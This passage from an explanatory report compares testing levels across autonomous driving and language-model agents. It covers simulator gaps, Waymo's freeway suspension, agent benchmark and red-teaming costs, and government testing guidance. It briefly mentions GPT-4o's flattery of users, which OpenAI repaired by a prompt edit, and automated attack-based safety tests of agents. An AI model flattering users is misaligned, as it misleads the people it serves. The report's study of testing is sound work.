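These results suggest that a developer who uses the fixed-image test for screening should take a failure seriously but still run the next test after a pass. The fixed-image test detected only 74 of the 224 scenarios that went wrong in the simulator (33%).

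In the simulator, 83% of all the scenarios went wrong. The result of testing the software alone changed that chance only modestly, to the 97% in the table after a failure and to 77% after a pass.

A failed test is weaker evidence of a real fault when faults are rarer, as they would be with a better network. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 scenarios are dangerous, and the test still flags 33% of these and 2 in 46 of the safe ones, as it did in the study. It would flag 33 dangerous scenarios and about 39 safe ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The 2 in 46 is a rough estimate, so the exact share of false alarms is uncertain.

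Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, in which testing the network alone would be reliable enough to replace the simulator. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours. The best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time, and the rules differed from one network to another.

### A replication with a better cheap test

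Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that testing the network alone had missed so much because of how Ul Haq and colleagues scored it. Averaging errors over a whole drive can hide a few bad seconds. The correct steering angles also came from an automatic driver that stayed in its lane, so the driver saw different images from those seen by a network drifting out of the lane.

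Stocco and colleagues therefore measured the error only in the three seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data. They used new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur, trained to drive a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it. Each network drove 18 failing and 18 normal scenarios in each setting.

In the simulator, the two kinds of test now agreed in 94% of cases for Autumn and 100% for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83% of cases for Autumn and 86% for Chauffeur. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over the whole drive, the test on images missed more than half of the failures in the simulator.

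The earlier asymmetry also disappeared. On the physical car, the improved test missed only two of 36 failures but raised nine false alarms in 36 normal drives. Some of the false alarms occurred only because the network drove in a different style from the human who supplied the correct angles, for example by starting to turn a little earlier.

The replication shows that the images contained evidence of most failures, so much of the problem came from the measure rather than the level of testing. However, Stocco and colleagues could choose the right three seconds only because they had already watched the car leave the road. Their method is a good way to diagnose a failure after a closed-loop test, but its success is much weaker evidence that a developer could skip that test.

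In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between the parts of a driving system during closed-loop simulated drives, then used them to test the planning module alone. These module tests detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and reduced the time needed to reproduce them by 44% to 78%. A developer can therefore find a failure once in full simulation and use the faster module tests to check repairs.

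### Simulators compared with small physical cars

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways that simulation can mislead testers. A simulator gives false confidence when it is too easy and hides real failures, and false alarms when it produces failures that do not occur in reality.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both in one experiment. They had a small car avoid obstacles in four settings that replaced the simulation with reality step by step. They tested two driving systems, a single network that steered from camera images and a modular system with separate parts for detecting obstacles by laser and for planning a path. The table shows how many drives failed.

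| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles in real sensor data | Real car and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

A developer relying on simulation alone would have rejected the single network on a course it could drive and approved it in a room where it always failed. Using a real car with simulated sensors hardly helped. Real sensor data helped much more, which suggests that realistic sensor data mattered more here than an accurate model of the car's movement.

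The researchers also traced the modular system's fault to its obstacle detection. When they gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight drives. The fault had not shown up in simulation because the simulator supplied perfect sensor data. The number of drives was small, but the pattern was consistent.

An earlier experiment suggests that a simulator can help testers choose which physical tests to run. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella distorted the camera images with effects such as blur and fog. The outcome was equally severe in the simulator and on a small physical car in 58% of 285 cases, and worse on the physical car in 27%. Image patterns designed to force the car off the road never worked better on the physical car than in the simulator.

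The simulated car passed 86 of the tests with distorted or manipulated images, but the physical car failed 25 of these. The researchers measured how uncertain the network had been in the simulator. If they had repeated only the tests with above-median uncertainty, they would have run about half as many physical tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. They set this cut-off using the same tests, so it may work less well on new ones. They also trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, so some of the differences may come from training.

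### Waymo's staged expansion

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, combines these steps in a commercial service. Stocco and colleagues cite it as an example of the usual practice of driving on closed tracks before public roads. They also describe SurfelGAN, Waymo's technique for generating realistic sensor data for simulations. This technique addresses the weakness that mattered most in the small-car experiment.

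Waymo has expanded on public roads by area, type of road and group of riders. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, it began extending its service south from San Francisco in August 2024, reaching Mountain View in June 2025 and part of San Jose that November. Waymo had tested on freeways in Phoenix since 2024 and had driven millions of freeway miles in three regions before offering freeway rides to the public on November 12, 2025. The first freeway passengers had volunteered to try new features, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025).

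Each stage limits how many people a new fault can affect, as limited internal use did for OpenAI's model. But expanding to a new type of road also changes the conditions the software has to handle. Before the launch, Waymo's software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and within a year both had caused trouble.

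### The crash comparison

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The 82% figure covers its rider-only miles, driven with no human behind the wheel. By November 2025, Waymo had reported more than 100 million driverless miles since 2019, according to IBTimes UK.

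Chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over such a long distance. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 180. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's count, the true reduction would probably be between about 79% and 85%.

The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways. A robotaxi that drove only on freeways, and was exactly as safe there as people are, would look much safer than human drivers if it were compared with their average for all roads. A fair comparison therefore has to match the kinds of road and count minor crashes the same way for both groups, since a company may record crashes that human drivers never report.

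Outside evidence partly supports Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News for *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving vehicles should meet a higher standard than human drivers.

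The evidence on deaths is weaker because they are much rarer than injuries. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues add that software changes can require new evidence. Waymo's driverless miles span years of software changes and are probably mostly city driving, so they are weak evidence of how a new version handles a closed freeway.

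### The freeway suspension

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to freeways in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Kelety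 (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

The crash comparison could not have revealed the problem, because a car that enters a closure and drives past construction workers without hitting anyone adds a safe mile to the record. The DMV instead treated each entry as a hazard, whether or not it caused harm. A more useful measure for Waymo would be how often its cars enter a closure when they encounter one, since entries per mile would also fall if there were less roadwork.

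The US regulator gave two causes for the earlier incidents, and they call for different tests. Sometimes the software failed to detect the closure signs. A developer can look for that flaw cheaply by testing the detection software on images of signs, including dirty, partly hidden or badly lit ones. In other cases, the software prioritized avoiding another hazard. A closed-loop test can find that flaw only if it includes both the closure and the hazard, because the software may handle either one correctly on its own.

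The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The corrections may have been too specific to the earlier closures, or the new incidents may have had a different cause. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Besides replaying the known incidents, Waymo would need to vary the position of the signs, the surrounding traffic and the layout of the closure, and to include closures it had not used while making the corrections.

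### How far the lessons apply to language-model agents

Giving a language model a prepared conversation and checking its next response is much like what Ul Haq and colleagues did with fixed images. In real use, an agent's earlier actions affect its later inputs, so the clearest lesson for the online shop is that it also needs closed-loop tests, in which the agent has to work with the results of its own actions. When such a test fails, the shop can replay the step where the error began, as *DeFT* does for planning modules.

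The small-car experiment also suggests that tests should use real inputs, even if other parts are simulated. The shop could simulate payments but use real customer messages, with their spelling mistakes and missing order numbers, because tidy invented messages could hide the same kind of weakness that perfect sensor data hides.

Other advantages of testing cars do not apply to AI agents. Physics largely determines where a car goes after it turns its wheels, so a simulator can calculate the next camera view. Other drivers are harder to simulate, but they share the same roads and traffic rules. An agent's next input may be a customer's angry reply, a changed web page or an error from another company's software, which a simulator cannot calculate with equations.

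Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and a harm that people already count, the injury crash. An agent's tasks can range from answering one question to rewriting a program over several days, and its failures from a wrong refund to a leaked address, and some failures leave no visible sign. Without a common unit or a human benchmark, the shop cannot calculate a figure like Waymo's 82% for its agent as a whole. It can calculate one for a narrow task such as refunds, by counting the agent's wrong payments and comparing them with those made by its staff.

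## What tests and repairs cost at each level

Applying the break-even rule from electronics to an AI product requires estimates of four costs. The first is building a test, which means writing its tasks, its scoring and any simulated environment. The second is running it, which means paying for computation, grading and any human testers. The third is repairing a flaw, which means finding the cause, changing something and testing again. The fourth is the cost of the harm the flaw does before it is removed. A developer pays the first two whether or not there is a flaw.

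### Building a test and keeping it useful

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared system for running agent benchmarks. Setting up a single benchmark could previously take a person-week, because each came with its own software and data formats. The shared system cut this to hours.

Ndzomga (2026) calculated in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that the median agent on the leaderboard's customer-service benchmark cost $22 to run through all 50 tasks. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, a person-week of engineering costs $4,000. If setting up such a test takes one person-week, setup would cost about as much as running the test 180 times.

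Carelessly built benchmarks and scaffolds waste the money spent on running tests. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of that customer-service benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for runs on one scaffold when they discovered that its built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark, and they had to discard all the results from that scaffold.

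Tests that need human experts cost much more to build. RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, includes 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. At $100 an hour, those attempts would have cost up to $56,800.

Maintaining tests adds to their cost. *Asymmetric Eval Economics* (2026), a commentary, lists work that teams tend to leave out of their budgets, such as regrading old cases when a model gains an ability, fixing unreliable judge models, retiring outdated cases and writing new attacks.

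### The price of one run

The cheapest component tests are lists of questions with fixed answers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price at which any model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The price fell from $300 per 1,000 questions in January 2025 to $0.40 less than 18 months later.

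Agent tests cost more than tests of the model alone because the scaffold runs the model many times per task, usually with a growing history in the input. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. The average cost of running one agent through a benchmark ranged from $13 to more than $450. They left one expensive model out of the costliest benchmark because they expected testing it there to cost about $20,000.

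In Ndzomga's figures for the same leaderboard, the median agent cost $0.18 per programming-contest problem, $0.44 per customer-service task and $3.26 per software repair. Customer-service costs ranged from $0.01 to $3.61 per task, depending on the agent.

The choice of model and scaffold causes much of this spread. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the ninefold gap doesn't measure the scaffold's effect alone. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that inconsistent cost accounting distorts comparisons between agents on this leaderboard.

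Safety tests of agents have similar prices. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), Feng, Lin and colleagues generated tests automatically and ran them on four agent products. The median run used 155,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At the prices Kapoor and colleagues list, this comes to about 22 cents for GPT-5 and about $2.55 for Claude Opus 4.1, before any discount for repeated input. These estimates exclude the cost of the second agent that conducts the attack and of the simulated email, payment and code services that each test needs.

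Long research tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each to run. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 research papers, and Hugging Face estimates that one complete evaluation costs about $9,500. Running the agent costs about $400 per paper, and grading with a small judge model adds $66. Grading with a stronger judge would cost about $830 per paper, more than twice the cost of running the agent.

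At the deployment level, much of the cost is labor. Developers rarely publish what they pay expert red-teamers, so estimates have to start from working hours. Five experts working for two weeks at $100 an hour would cost $40,000. Paying testers $30 an hour to talk to the shop's agent might cost $5 per ten-minute conversation. An A/B test needs no paid testers, but it exposes real customers to risk. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use, and OpenAI's expanded system adds about 20% to the computation it monitors.

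### How falling model prices change the bill

Roodman and Bye found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 13-fold per year. The decline was fastest just after models first reached the score, at a rate of 75-fold per year, and slowed to 4.7-fold per year two years later. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

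A developer gets the full benefit of falling prices only by continuing to test models of the same ability. Many developers instead move to the newest model, which may cost as much as the last one did. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for one pass through the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Three leading models cost $715, $760 and $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per task. This is about half the median that Ndzomga found for a 50-task version of the benchmark, a much smaller difference than a 13-fold yearly fall would suggest. The comparison is rough because the scaffolds and the mix of models differ.

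Falling model prices also do little to reduce the cost of human labour. Suppose a test costs $100 in computation and $400 in staff time. If computation becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $500 to about $408. Automated tests therefore become cheaper relative to expert red-teaming and human trials, unless models can take over some of the experts' work.

Developers can also save money by running less of a test. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks but barely changed how the agents ranked. The smaller set was much less reliable for predicting their actual scores, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Hugging Face reports that the computation for benchmarks of fixed questions has been reduced 100-fold to 200-fold with nearly the same ranking.

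Shi and colleagues shorten runs by stopping them early. They trained small programs on past runs to predict whether an agent will succeed, and they stop a run when the prediction reaches a high enough confidence level. On SWE-bench Verified, this ended about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. The measured success rate changed by 1.1 percentage points on average.

These savings are useful when choosing between agents but risky when looking for rare failures. The tasks that Ndzomga drops include those that nearly every agent passes, where a rare failure would be hardest to notice. Stopping a run early could also miss a harmful action near its end.

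### What it costs to support a low failure rate

Suppose the shop wants evidence that its agent sends a wrong refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 runs, so after that many runs without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one run failed, the shop would need about 47,000 runs in total to say the same.

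The table lists prices for 30,000 runs of different tests. The last two prices are assumptions, based on the expert making two attempts per hour at $100 an hour.

| Test | Price per run | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question, cheapest price in mid-2026 | $0.0004 | $12 |
| Multiple-choice question, cheapest price in January 2025 | $0.30 | $9,000 |
| Customer-service task with an agent | $0.44 | $13,200 |
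| Software repair with an agent | $3.26 | $97,800 |
| Conversation with a paid tester | $5 | $150,000 |
| Attack by an expert | $50 | $1,500,000 |

The $12 test can show that the model rarely gives a wrong answer to questions of a certain kind, but not that the agent rarely sends a wrong refund. To show that, the shop needs at least the $13,200 test, with tasks that resemble its customers' requests.

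The tasks also have to differ from one another. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which the success rate was 60% for a single run but 25% for passing the same task eight times in a row. If every run had an independent 60% chance of passing, the second rate would be only about 1.7% (0.6⁸). The difference suggests that agents pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. Running 300 tasks 100 times each therefore gives much weaker evidence about new tasks than running 30,000 different ones.

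Measuring how consistently an agent performs a task still requires repeated runs, which multiply the cost. Hugging Face estimates that running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Grading errors mean that even more runs are needed. If the grader notices only 80% of wrong refunds, the shop needs about 37,500 runs without a detected failure to support the same claim. The shop may do better to spend the money on testing likely triggers, such as conversations that mention a lawyer.

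### What it costs to test combinations

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. With 20 modules there are

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs

20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6 = 1,140 triples

Suppose the shop tests each combination on 100 customer-service tasks at $0.44 each, or $44 per combination. Testing the modules one at a time costs $880, testing the pairs $8,360 and testing the triples about $50,000. Testing every pair to the standard of 1 failure in 10,000 would cost about $2.5 million. Adding a 21st module would create 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

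A developer seldom needs to test every combination of modules. If it sells one product with all 20 modules switched on, it can test that product. The number of combinations matters more when customers can switch modules on and off, or when an agent changes its own memory and tools.

Even then, one run can cover many pairs. With 20 modules that can each be on or off, eight well-chosen configurations cover every on-off combination of every pair. At 100 tasks each, they would cost $352 instead of $8,360. But a failure shows only that something in the configuration is wrong, so the shop needs more tests to find the pair responsible. Another module may also hide the problem. Eight configurations will not cover all triples, and Zhang and colleagues found 18 unsafe triples in which every pair was safe.

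Feng and colleagues faced a similar problem with attacks, because their lists of 124 risks, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment allow 286,440 combinations. They sampled ten environments for each pairing of risk and method, then removed incompatible and duplicate cases, which left 39,078 candidates. They turned 1,600 of these into working tests and ran each in three settings, one without an attack and two with different kinds of attack. At 22 cents per run, the 4,800 runs would cost roughly $1,100 for one agent, compared with about $26,000 for all the candidates.

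### Tests paid for once and tests paid for at every update

A developer can reuse a component's test results in every product that contains it. Suppose the shop's owner runs ten online shops with the same adapter and retrains it four times a year. A $500 test of each new version costs $2,000 a year, or $200 per shop.

Each shop also has its own prompts, tools and settings. If all ten change these every month and run a $500 test of the assembled agent each time, together they spend $60,000 a year on tests. This is a strong reason to check for a flaw in the component test whenever it can be found there.

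Development also multiplies the cost, because a team may test dozens of versions before releasing one. At the June 2026 prices that Shi and colleagues list, 24 passes through SWE-bench Verified would cost about $17,000 to $22,000.

Component tests can also be a recurring expense. The makers of Pythia, a family of open models, published 2,464 versions saved at different points in training. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing so many versions can cost more than training the models.

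A test result also goes out of date when the component changes, and a developer who rents a model may not know about the change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. The shop could check for this by running a small, cheap set of questions every day and repeating the full test when the answers shift. Ndzomga similarly recommends reduced tests for routine use and full tests at the start, after major changes and when checking for drift.

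Different organisations also often pay to run the same test. Hugging Face argues that they could avoid much of this duplicate spending by publishing complete records of each run in a shared format. A single accuracy score is much less useful to others because it leaves out the scaffold, the prompt and the individual results.

### Where the claim about late repairs comes from

Software engineers have long believed that flaws found later cost far more to repair. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the claim to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976. A chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, based on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, showed the relative cost of a repair rising about 100-fold before the software reached its users. His curve for small projects was much flatter.

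The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier mistakes. One wrong sentence in a specification may lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals that also need correction.

In a popular version of the claim, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online note about these figures, traces them through a textbook by Roger Pressman to IBM course notes from 1981. The software consultant Hillel Wayne, quoted in Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'*, says the IBM study behind the popular chart does not exist.

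Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about software folklore, also criticises Boehm's evidence. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he argues that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited and that one of them found a 2-to-1 ratio in the opposite direction.

Defenders reply that the old figures may have been right for their time. *Why I don’t Myth the Old Days* (2023) argues that critics such as Bossavit overlook how different software development was when Pressman wrote. As Slashdot's *Software Defects* points out, Boehm himself gave a lower ratio in 2001 for small, non-critical systems, closer to 5 to 1 than 100 to 1.

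### What 171 software projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers logged when they introduced and removed each flaw. The researchers estimated the time per flaw by dividing the total time spent on a review or test by the number of flaws it removed. The table gives median times in minutes.

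| Where the flaw arose | Found in the first review | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Some late repairs took longer, but no median more than tripled, and only one increase was statistically significant. Flaws introduced in planning took 8 minutes to repair when developers found them in the first review and 24 minutes when they found them in unit tests. The slowest tenth of repairs to requirements took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

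The results are good evidence against a universal 100-fold rise, but not against a smaller one, because repair times varied so much that a real doubling could have gone undetected in some comparisons. Ruling out a moderate increase would require an equivalence test, like the one Gringras used for scaffolds.

The projects were also mostly small, with a median team of six people, and Boehm had already found a flatter curve for small projects. All used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method that emphasises finding flaws early. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. Menzies and colleagues do not claim the results apply to other ways of working, and they suggest very large systems may still show the old pattern.

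The study's most important limitation for AI products is that its data end before the software is delivered. It measured developers' time, so it leaves out harm to users and the cost of repairing software already in use.

### Quick repairs and growing harm in AI products

In electronics, repairs become more expensive at higher levels because technicians have to take the equipment apart. AI developers can often change the assembled product directly, as OpenAI did when it reduced GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt. Retraining the model would almost certainly have taken longer.

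Repairing an AI system can therefore get cheaper at higher levels, while repairing hardware gets more expensive. But finding the cause may take much longer than making the change, as it did with Claude Code's caching bug. Restoring an older version works only if that version is acceptable. A prompt edit can also add a new flaw, as Claude Code's length limit did, so the cost of an edit should include retesting the product.

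Harm usually grows with the number of users and the time it takes to find the flaw. Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day and 0.5% of them mention a lawyer. The adapter then causes ten wrong promises a day. If each costs the shop $40, it loses $400 a day, or $10,000 if it finds the flaw after 25 days. Three shops of the same size with the same adapter would lose $30,000 in total.

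A faster repair saves only part of this total. If retraining the adapter takes ten days and a prompt edit takes one, the edit saves $3,600 in each shop. Finding the flaw before launch would have saved all $10,000. Some harm continues after the repair, because withdrawing something an agent has published does not remove existing copies.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that some AI repairs reverse the hardware pattern, but the total cost often does not. A small internal tool with ten careful users may be cheaper to repair after release than to test thoroughly. For a product with millions of users, even a flaw that takes an hour to repair can be worth finding early.

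### When a $500 component test pays for itself

Suppose the owner of the shops considers a $500 test for every change to the adapter. About 5% of changes contain a flaw, and the test detects 60% of them. The expected saving per change is

0.05 × 0.60 × *S* = 0.03 × *S*

where *S* is the amount saved by finding one flaw early. If the repair itself costs the same either way, *S* is the harm avoided.

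The test costs $500 per change, which is less than the expected saving of $900 with three shops (*S* = $30,000) but more than the $300 expected with one (*S* = $10,000). Over 100 changes, the test would cost $50,000 and find three of the five flaws, saving $90,000 with three shops or $30,000 with one.

The test breaks even when it saves about $16,700 per flaw ($500 ÷ 0.03). With one shop, that would happen if the flaw went unnoticed for 42 days instead of 25. With three shops, the test would still pay for itself if it detected only 34% of flaws, or if only 3% of changes contained one.

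If the test wrongly flags 10% of sound changes and each investigation costs $1,000, false alarms add $95 per change. The test still saves money with three shops, but the net saving falls from $400 to $305 per change.

A component test may not be worth its cost if a later test would catch the same flaws. Suppose the owner already tests the assembled agent, and that test would catch 80% of the same flaws before launch. The component test then prevents only a fifth of the harm, or $6,000 per flaw with three shops. Ignoring any difference in repair costs, its expected saving falls to $180, less than the $500 it costs. But if none of the later test's questions mention a lawyer, that test would miss this flaw every time, and the component test would keep its full value. The owner should therefore spend the $500 on questions that the later test does not cover.

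## Official guidance on which level to test

The owner of the online shops needs to know what other tests cover before spending money on the questions they leave out. This is difficult when the owner buys the model from a supplier, because each holds part of the evidence. Public bodies in Singapore, the United States and the European Union each divide the testing work differently.

### Singapore starts with the whole application

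The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It recommends testing the finished application's outputs first, for five risks: false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and vulnerability to attack. If the outputs fall short, testers examine the components to find the cause. They can test a component alone, or remove it and see how the application's results change.

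Electronics manufacturers test in the opposite order, starting at the lowest level. Singapore's order makes sense for a builder that bought its model and can often repair the product by editing a prompt or a filter. IMDA also intends its tests to supplement the usual software tests of individual parts, so the two approaches differ less than their order suggests.

IMDA recommends component tests even when the outputs look good, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For example, the shop's agent might retrieve the wrong policy document and still state the right return deadline, because the model guessed a common one. The fault would appear only when the shop changed its deadline.

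The guide suggests 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If 200 prompts produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. IMDA acknowledges that rare failures need far more prompts, but its estimate of roughly 10,000 to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence is too low. That many prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. For rare failures, IMDA recommends adding red-teaming or large-scale simulation.

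In July 2026, Singapore AISI adapted this approach for agents, drawing on discussions in an international network of government AI testing bodies. It advises evaluators to name some failures that are unacceptable whatever the average score, and to retest until they are gone. For other failures, evaluators can compare the product with its previous version or with human performance. It lists comparing results from different products as an unsolved problem.

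The guidance is voluntary, so the builder decides whether to test and normally pays for the testing, whether its own staff or an outside firm does it. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 companies deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a separate exercise in which IMDA worked with Singapore Airlines and a testing firm on the airline's search assistant.

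### The United States tests one application in three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications planned meals, planned trips or discussed television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for information a product must protect, such as personal data.

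ARIA has three "testing levels". In model testing, NIST sends the application prepared prompts. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules, and in field testing, they use it as ordinary users would. All three levels, including model testing, test the finished application, and they differ mainly in who writes the prompts. So the pilot cannot show what a test of the model alone would have missed, but it shows how much the result depends on the kind of test.

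The prepared test had only 16 prompts across the three tasks. Red-teaming was much larger. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled in an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. Annotators then rated a selection of the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications. The maximum is 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

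| Application | Prepared prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Prepared prompts gave the lowest score for two applications and by far the highest for the meal planner. That high score comes from only eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". These prompts may have been riskier than most users' requests.

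Part of the variation arises because the three tests used different sets of questions. Only five questions appeared in all three. Averaging those five gives the television guide 2.3 for prepared prompts, 3.7 for red-teaming and 2.9 for field testing, so its highest score now comes from red-teaming instead of field testing. The order of the three tests stays the same for the other two applications.

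The overall score in each example equals the highest of the three, so one harsh test can determine it. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain that there are not yet good methods for measuring uncertainty when results are combined this way. They consider the approach better for describing a system than for comparing systems. In 111 of 741 judgements made before calibration, the annotators could not determine whether the application had broken its rules.

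NIST designed and ran the pilot, and the developers gave it access to their applications. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming exercise. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that developers do not receive a certificate for taking part. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a group in NIST's AI consortium will help develop a toolkit for assessing risks through ARIA.

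Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does test models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply these models with safeguards reduced or removed. This helps evaluators measure what a model can do but does not show how a product with its safeguards on will behave. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

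The centre also works at the deployment level. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes its plan to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, test AI within real government workflows. The government would then be testing both models before release and products in its own offices. A private company like the shop has to arrange its own deployment tests.

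### The European Union separates models from systems

The EU's AI Act sets different testing duties for model suppliers and system builders. Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests. Builders of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must test the system against measures chosen in advance before putting it on the market. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, ahead of those on high-risk systems.

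The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for suppliers to show that they meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models, not systems, but recognises that a model's effects depend on the software around it. The code asks suppliers to bring out a model's full abilities during evaluation, for example by adjusting the scaffold, tools and amount of computation. Where misuse is a concern, their effort has to match that of realistic attackers.

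The test conditions also have to match the model's expected use, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent access to tools. Expected use includes products that the supplier plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models unless the supplier can rule out a similar use of its own model. So a chat test of hacking ability is not enough if the supplier knows that customers run its models as coding agents with a command line.

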